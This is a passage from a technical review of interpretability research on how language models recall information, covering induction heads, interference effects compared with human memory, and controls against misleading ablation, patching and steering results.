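| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |

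Removing induction heads lowered the probability in all five models. Removing random heads raised it in four, possibly because some other heads normally work against this kind of copying. In the fifth, the base version of Gemma, removing random heads lowered the probability nearly as much as removing induction heads did, so the drop in that model isn't specific to induction heads.

Most of these probabilities are small. A model that assigned equal probability to all 500 words would give each one 0.2%, so the peak in the base version of Qwen is high only relative to the other words in the list.

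A second experiment tested recall directly. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the last list. Llama and Qwen learned to do this, but Mistral and Gemma didn't do it reliably. After one letter, the tuned versions of Llama and Qwen produced the next letter in the list with probability 0.98 and 0.97. Removing 50 induction heads lowered these probabilities to 0.28 and 0.00, while removing 50 random heads resulted in 0.90 and 1.00. Removing 100 random heads lowered them to 0.21 and 0.00, about as much as removing 100 induction heads did, so the experiment distinguishes induction heads from others only when fewer heads are removed.

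#### How the pattern differs from human recall

The models' preference is much narrower than people's. It is concentrated on the next word, with no matching rise for the previous word. Bajaj and colleagues take this as a sign of a retrieval process specific to transformers.

An earlier paper, *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, a leading model of human free recall, and found them similar in behavior and mechanism. The two findings are compatible because attention can spread over several words while the output still favors one.

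In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch. In the models' induction heads, attention faded gradually over the words after the repeated one, but the researchers saw no gradual decline over the words before it. The models tended to recall words in order, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers ablated the induction heads.

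During training, the number of heads that met the researchers' criterion on Wikipedia text rose from 4, presumably by chance, to 20 after 4,000 steps. Mistry and colleagues also trained versions with stronger or weaker signals for word order. Doubling the strength of these signals raised the average induction score from 0.0024 to 0.0055 without changing how well the model predicted ordinary text.

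### When early items disrupt later ones

Psychologists distinguish proactive interference, in which earlier material disrupts memory for later material, from retroactive interference, in which the reverse happens.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested proactive interference in models with 0.6 billion to over 600 billion weights. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of competing items and never leveled off. Some models could describe a good strategy for the task, but this didn't improve their performance. The paper concludes that models' resistance to interference closely parallels human working memory.

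That comparison looks weaker when both directions are tested. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used prompts that gave 46 categories a series of changing values, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". They then asked for either the first or the latest value of each category. Only the question differed between the two conditions.

With 300 values per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models were better overall at recalling first values, so early items disrupted later ones more than later items disrupted early ones. The average gap was 1.73 times its standard deviation across models. In comparable experiments, people usually forget the old pairing more readily than the new one, though this can reverse after long practice with the earlier material.

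The layout of the prompts may explain part of the gap. The first values of all categories appear together at the beginning, while the latest values are scattered because the updates come in shuffled order, and some may be well before the end. The latest values may therefore be harder to find.

Some of the published scores also look wrong. Each model's overall score combines its accuracy at all levels of interference. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values (186.4), although GPT-5's accuracy with 300 values is 38% and o1's is 100%. Five other models all score exactly 162.5. The direction of the effect is probably correct, because the effect is large and every model shows it, but comparisons between individual models are less reliable.

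The asymmetry varied widely between models. On a scale up to about 188, o1 scored 186 for first values and 22 for latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 and 170. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later token can attend to them. That applies to all 39 models, so it can't explain why the gap is so small in Claude 4.5 Opus. They describe their explanations as untested and propose ablating attention heads to check them.

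The bias toward early items also contrasts with the N-back results, where Xiong and colleagues found a bias toward recent ones. The memory profile of language models therefore depends on the task, and so does whether it matches the human one.

### From similar errors to a shared mechanism

In the N-back tests, these models perform worse as N grows, and lures cause errors, even though every letter remains available in the prompt. The same errors in people therefore don't prove that a limited store has lost something. The results don't show which explanation of the human errors is right.

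Gong describes the models' mechanism as similar to interference accounts of human working memory, in which items remain available but compete when a person uses them. But the precision and interference accounts predict the same lure errors, so comparing them in models required interventions on activations. Gong acknowledges that there is no equally direct evidence in people to distinguish retrieving the wrong letter from misusing the right one.

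To support the claim that people and models share a mechanism, researchers would need an experiment that affects both in the same way. Blurring the distractors won't work for people, because in N-back almost every letter is a distractor for one decision and the target for another. The intervention on models avoids this problem by changing the activations separately for each decision. A cue might work for both. The experimenter could show people the series and then mark which position to compare, and could move a model's attention to that position. If lure errors mostly disappeared in people but persisted in models, people and models would be failing at different steps.

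The proposed mechanism should also predict human data in detail, including differences between people. *Sequence-to-sequence models with attention mechanistically map to the architecture of human memory* does this for free recall. It matches the parts of a translation network with attention to those of a psychological model, the contextual maintenance and retrieval model. After the researchers fitted the network to human data, it predicted people's recall more accurately than the psychological model did. This is stronger evidence than a shared pattern of errors, but because the network was fitted to people's behavior, the result doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text recalls lists in the same way.

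To support a proposed mechanism, a test has to show that other mechanisms fail where it succeeds. At present, several systems reproduce the basic decline. Gong found it in a selective state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of looking back with attention. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers to the circuits between the frontal cortex and the striatum that select what enters working memory. Interference at readout and selection at entry could both occur in the same brain, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

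Anyone claiming that people and models share a memory mechanism also has to explain why they behave differently. If induction heads work like human episodic memory, researchers need to explain why people often recall the previous word and models rarely do. If interference at readout limits both people and models, researchers also need to explain why interference in all 39 models runs in the opposite direction from the one usually seen in people.

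## Errors that mislead interventions and the controls that expose them

A correctly executed intervention can still lead to the wrong conclusion. A component may look unimportant because another does the same job. An edit may put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. If researchers search many layers and report only the strongest result, that result may be due to chance. An effect found with one kind of prompt may disappear with another.

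### When either of two components is enough

A hypothetical model outputs 1 when it recalls a fact and 0 when it doesn't. Two components, A and B, are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. One version of the model can recall the fact with either component, while the other needs both.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A removed | 1 | 0 |
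| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring A | 1 | 0 |

If either of two components, A or B, is enough for the model to produce the answer, removing only one changes nothing, so an ablation study that tests them separately would make both look irrelevant. Restoring either one brings back the whole answer, so a patching study would make each look fully responsible. If the model needs both, removing either one makes it look essential, while restoring it alone makes it look useless. The simplest control is to test both removal and restoration on each component, and then to remove or restore A and B together.

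Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that removing and restoring a component measure different quantities in a transformer. Here, removing a component means giving it the value it has in the corrupted run. The two effects differ by an interaction term:

*interaction = clean − clean with A removed − corrupted with A restored + corrupted*

*effect of removing A = effect of restoring A + interaction*

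The interaction is −1 when either component is enough (1 − 1 − 1 + 0), +1 when the model needs both (1 − 0 − 0 + 0), and 0 when A and the rest of the model contribute additively. In a transformer it usually isn't 0, because the residual stream carries other information around every component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output. The term "natural indirect effect" can also mislead, because Pearl's version corresponds to restoring a component, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that uses the term for the effect of removing it.

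Researchers measured the effects of restoring and removing each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Restoring one head that copies the correct name raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Removing the same head lowered it by only 0.29, ranking it twelfth. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked among the top 26 by removal, but only one of them did by restoration. The corrupted prompts contained no repeated name, so these heads had nothing to detect when the researchers restored them one at a time.

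Similar prompts make the two measures agree, because neither the component nor its surroundings change much between runs. On a grammar task where the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task it was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But similar prompts can make important components look unimportant. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 when ranked by removal, although one had ranked second before.

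Removing groups of heads reveals effects that single removals can't. The damage from removing one backup head rose from 0.05 in the intact network to 0.31 once the main name-copying heads were gone. Three other heads had a negative interaction term, which suggests redundancy, but removing the name-copying heads hardly changed their effect. So the interaction term can show that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but it can't identify which part. Removing all 144 heads did less damage (3.7) than removing only the 26 heads of the known circuit (4.8), because the other heads push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

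A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and far more groups of three or more, so researchers can test only the combinations they have reason to suspect. This limit matters for factual recall, where Hochman and colleagues found a second working path for about four facts in five.

### When other components compensate

In the example above, B was on all along, but components can also change what they do after a researcher removes another one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports this in a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact.

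"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" measures each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their original values. The total effect is the change in that score when ablation replaces the layer's output with its value from another prompt and later layers respond. Ablation should lower the score by at least the direct effect, since it may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, it lowered the score by less.

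Ablating a layer can understate its direct contribution to the answer's score because later layers compensate. Later attention layers contribute more after an ablation. In one example, removing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 add more to the answer's score. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, lower it less when an ablation weakens that answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributes 1 point would lower the score by only about 0.3.

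A small ablation effect doesn't show that a layer contributes little, because other layers may compensate. Compensation doesn't show that the model has a backup copy of the fact, either. In the model McGrath and colleagues studied, almost all the compensation after ablations at layer 23 came from MLP layers that had stopped suppressing the answer. Earlier work had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This model was trained without dropout, and McGrath and colleagues leave the cause open.

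Later layers can compensate for an ablated layer, so the control is to record what every later layer contributes before and after the ablation. A researcher can also prevent compensation by holding later layers at their original values, but this measures only the ablated layer's direct effect. Early layers affect the answer mainly through later ones, so their direct effect is small even when they matter. Holding later layers fixed also combines a damaged layer with undamaged later ones, which the model would never do by itself.

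### Edited activations the model never produces

Most experiments that copy an activation from a real run copy only part of it, and the resulting mixture can fall outside the range of activations the model naturally produces. Suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), is 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that some combination will leave the natural range unless that range is a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

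They also tested three methods in practice: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned subspaces. In each case, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differed from each other. This doesn't by itself make the published results wrong. For instance, if the next matrix discards the unnatural part, that part can't affect anything later.

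A small network from the same paper shows how the problem can become serious. It has three units that can't go below 0, and it assigns an input to class A if their sum is positive. The researchers took two inputs from each class and added the average difference between the classes to the inputs from class B:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First from A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
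| Second from A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both from B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First from B, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second from B, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the class to A, so the intervention appears to succeed completely. But the first edit works through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at the output would mistake the result for evidence about how the network normally recognizes A. The subspace illusion in MLP layers is a similar case.

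An edit can also do damage that does not appear in any context the researcher tested. Grant and colleagues added a signal from the surrounding context to the network. The edited input still gave class A when this signal was below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gave a third class, which natural inputs never produce while the signal is below 1.

One possible safeguard is to move the edited activation to the nearest average of natural activations from class A. In the small network, this cancels the change of class, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the unnatural state caused the change. The inference is weaker than it seems, because an average of natural activations isn't necessarily a natural activation. Here, the nearest such average is the midpoint of the two inputs from A, and the network gives that midpoint a sum of 0, so it doesn't assign it to A either.

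Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to a method that learns which subspace to swap. The penalty pulls each edited activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, a small penalty made the edits more natural without reducing the method's accuracy. In artificial data, subspaces learned this way also worked better on classes not seen in training. The researchers acknowledge that smaller departures from the natural range only reduce the risk, and that they have no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

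Using natural donor values helps because it rules out extreme intervention strengths, such as the factor of 200 in some entity-cell tests. Swapping a whole vector helps more than swapping part of one, but even a whole donor vector may never naturally occur alongside the other vectors in the prompt.

Controls matched for length test only whether any change of that length would have had the same effect, and a random direction can have too weak or too strong an effect to be a fair comparison. *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that random vectors can shift a model's output more than steering vectors of the same length. The paper therefore also uses real activation changes recorded for a different entity as a control, because they keep more of the structure of natural activations.

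### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose a researcher tests 20 layers, none of which matters, and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive for each. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A report that describes only the best layer will often describe noise. Selecting the best strength, direction or examples creates the same risk. For example, the entity-cell study reported the best of nine strengths on questions the intact model could answer.

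*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns that structure can score well on a metric even when it hardly differs from a random baseline, citing *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025). That second paper's title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which uncorrected statistics showed "activity" in a dead salmon.

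The most direct remedy is to make every choice using one set of facts and report the effect on another. Lu and colleagues did this in their search for the experts that matter for recall. The second set needs to contain different facts, not rewordings of the first, because a reworded fact may preserve the coincidence that made the original result look good. Even then, if both sets use the same template, the test can't show whether the result depends on that template.

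Shuffling the labels tests whether the search could produce the result without a real effect. The researcher assigns the labels at random and repeats every step, including the choice of layer. If there is no real effect, the real labels have a 1 in 100 chance of outperforming all of 99 shuffled sets. This control undercut the apparent gain from extra directions in Shih and colleagues' work on authority.

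Uncertainty intervals are often too narrow because they are calculated as if prompts about the same fact were independent. If an experiment tests 10 facts with 20 wordings each, and all wordings of a fact succeed or fail together, the 200 prompts provide only 10 independent results. The correct interval is then about 4.5 times (√20) as wide as one calculated from 200 independent results. Resampling whole facts corrects this. Chen and colleagues grouped related questions into blocks of four, averaged the results within each block, and resampled the blocks 20,000 times.

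Their study also shows how the number of tests affects which results pass. They ran 223 tests, each specified in a written protocol before they saw the outcome, and grouped them into families. Within each family, they used the Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. In a family of nine, the strongest result needs a p-value of at most 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. With this grouping, 159 tests passed. If all 223 had formed one family, the first threshold would have been about 0.0002, and 26 of those 159 would have failed. Neither grouping is obviously correct, but the paper reports both, so readers can judge the result. The protocols were internal, so outsiders can't check when the researchers wrote them.

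### When only the instruction changes

Most experiments on memory use one task at a time, so they don't show whether a component does the same thing in another task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) kept the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the instruction. Each prompt stated which of three connections existed: A to B, B to C, and A directly to C. Under one instruction, the model had to determine whether there was a path from A through B to C. Under the other, it had to determine whether A connected directly to C.

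The researchers studied three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream in each of five models. They shifted one head's output slightly and measured the effect later in the model, which they call influence. When the instruction changed in Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third rose from 0.011 to 0.024, while its influence on the residual stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. Its influence on the second head went from −0.0145 to nearly zero. The pattern of influence also changed in the other four models.

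One study reports that influence changed more than importance, where importance is the drop in the correct answer's lead when a component is replaced with its average. This comparison is weak evidence about the heads because one point in the residual stream made up at least 97.8% of the importance profile, measured by squared size. The profile could therefore hardly change, whatever the heads did.

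A second experiment is more convincing because the prompt stayed the same. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers added a vector to early activations, which made the model report the second fact although the prompt still asked for the first. The same later heads then responded to different facts. The researchers also estimated, before and after this edit, how one head's response depends on changes in an earlier head. The estimate for the current condition predicted the response to a new intervention better than the average of the two estimates did, reducing the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

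A label such as "the head that retrieves the city" should name the task in which researchers tested the head. Mohapatra and Bassett scored how far the edit shifted the response of all 672 heads in Gemma and all 1,600 in Qwen from the requested fact to the other one, and the shifts tended to be larger in deeper layers. But they measured influence only among a few selected components, and they chose models partly for their performance on such tasks, so it's unclear how common changes in influence are. The 72 heads that track the contents of boxes still did so after further training, but that training changed the weights while the task stayed the same.

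### When a swapped entity moves to another question

Chen and colleagues asked how much of the effect of replacing an entity carries over from one question to another. In their example, replacing the software name "SLIB" with "JDeveloper" should favor the answer "Oracle Corporation" when the question is about the developer and "Java" when it is about the programming language.

For two questions about the programming language, they recorded how the replacement changed the activations halfway through the model. They then added this change to the question about the developer, which still named SLIB, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the shift in log-probability between the two answers. Because they could also replace the name in the developer question itself, they knew what the shift should have been.

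The baseline predicts no shift. Its average error in Qwen2.5-0.5B was 2.87, and the transferred change reduced this by 45%, to 1.57. The reduction was 49% in Llama-3.2-1B and 22% in Gemma-2-2B. With two new sets of entities, the reduction was 38–51% for Qwen and Llama. Gemma did no better on the new sets until the researchers restored the marker that normally opens each of its texts, after which the reduction was at least 58%.

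#### Separating the shared part from the specific part

Part of the shift has nothing to do with what a question asks. The new name might make "Oracle Corporation" more likely in both questions, simply because JDeveloper and Oracle go together. To separate this part, Chen and colleagues measured each question's movement toward its own correct answer and calculated

*specific part = (movement in question 1 + movement in question 2) / 2*

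*shared part = (movement in question 1 − movement in question 2) / 2*

Suppose the developer question moves 3 units toward "Oracle Corporation" and away from "Java", and the language question moves 1 unit in the same direction. The language question has moved away from its own answer, so its movement counts as −1 in the specific part, which is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The shared part is (3 + 1)/2 = 2.

In the small models, the transferred change mainly reproduced the shared part. For Llama, the overall error fell by 49%, but the error on the specific part rose by 11%, so predicting no specific shift would have been more accurate. An intervention can therefore move the output toward the expected answer without transferring the retrieval of the fact the question asks for.

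The receiving question does contribute something. Adding the same change, unrelated to either question's topic, to both questions reduced the error on the specific part more than random changes or changes for another entity did. But all of these results concern relative probabilities of answers the models would almost never give. In the original tests on the small models, the median total probability of the scored answers was between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. The results therefore don't show whether the transfer would work as well for answers a model is likely to produce.

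### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Controls make an experiment more reliable, but the conclusion can still be stronger than the experiment allows. Joshi and colleagues sort claims by three levels that Pearl distinguished, which the Space Needle prompt can illustrate:

- Association: the vector at the last token of the name predicts the city.
- Intervention: changing that vector changes the answer, on average, over the tested prompts.
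- Counterfactual: on this prompt, the model would have answered "Paris" if the vector had been different.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of false results.

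Necessity can be treated as a counterfactual question about each prompt, and an average can hide differences between prompts. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%, the component was necessary under that ablation for half of the prompts, and only the per-prompt results show which ones.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for narrow claims about a network. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers know a network's causal structure exactly, down to individual weights, so they can rerun the same prompt with the edit and observe the result. Claims about meaning are harder to verify. To find out what the model would say "if it took the Space Needle to be in Paris", a researcher has to know which change to the activations amounts to that and which other activations should stay fixed, and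 rerunning the prompt can't settle either question.

### When more than one explanation fits

A quantity is identifiable if the evidence leaves only one possible value for it, but often the evidence leaves several. In a model where either component A or component B is enough to produce a fact, a circuit containing only one of them reproduces the output. A researcher who finds the circuit with A and stops looking may call it "the circuit" for the fact, though the circuit with B would have passed the same test.

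Learned features raise the same problem. The activation (3, 1) is 3 units of the direction (1, 0) plus 1 unit of (0, 1), but it is also 2 units of (1, 1) plus 1 unit of (1, −1). Both descriptions are exact, but they use different features. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe activations with few active features, which excludes many alternatives. Joshi and colleagues stress that this doesn't guarantee a unique answer. More varied data can help, because a method can't separate two concepts that always change together.

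*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) questions whether research should aim for a single correct description of a network. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only correct one. The paper suggests judging a description by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This is reasonable when competing descriptions predict the same result for every intervention, but researchers should still choose between descriptions that predict different results. For example, "only A produces the fact" and "either A or B can produce it" predict different results when A is removed, so removing A can show which is right.

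#### What benchmarks can settle

MIB, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark from Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), can compare methods on the same models and tasks. Some of its tests measure whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries a given variable. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes one of the tasks, in which a multiple-choice question asks for the color of coconuts and the correct answer is the second option, labeled C. If a researcher swaps in the position of the correct answer from another question, where the fourth option is correct, the model should choose the fourth option in the coconut question, labeled A.

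The score, interchange intervention accuracy, compares only the final outputs. As Muratore and Mathis point out, it doesn't test the steps of the researcher's proposed algorithm. Their own method requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer a swap should produce, with no algorithm, yet it did about as well on MIB as the standard method when both had the same data and training budget. A high score therefore shows that a method has found a way to manipulate the variable, but not that the model computes the variable in the proposed way or that no other subspace would work.

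Researchers can test a method more strictly on models with a known mechanism, because they can check its results against that mechanism. Some benchmarks use small transformers that a program called Tracr builds directly from code. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions in 99 of 129 such models, probably because Tracr keeps each variable in a separate subspace. A method could do well on these models and still fail on a trained one, where redundancy and compensation are common. The neurons that Chang and colleagues planted have a similar limit.

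### The least evidence for each kind of claim

| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The activation contains the information | A probe that works on new facts and clearly beats one trained on shuffled labels |
| Changing the component changes the answer | An effect on new facts that exceeds matched controls, with an interval calculated over facts |
| The component is sufficient | Restoring it alone brings the answer back, with a statement of what else was left running |
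| The component is necessary | Removing it from the intact model makes the answer fail on the prompts in question |
| The component plays no part | No effect when removed alone or with likely backups, and no sign that later layers compensate |
| The model normally uses this direction | An effect from swapping values of natural size, and a check that the swap opens no unused pathway |
| These weights store the fact | Deleting them removes the fact under many wordings, spares other facts, and leaves no advantage in relearning it |
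| This is the only mechanism | Tests that rule out specific alternatives |
| The component has this role in general | The same result with new facts, wordings, instructions and models |
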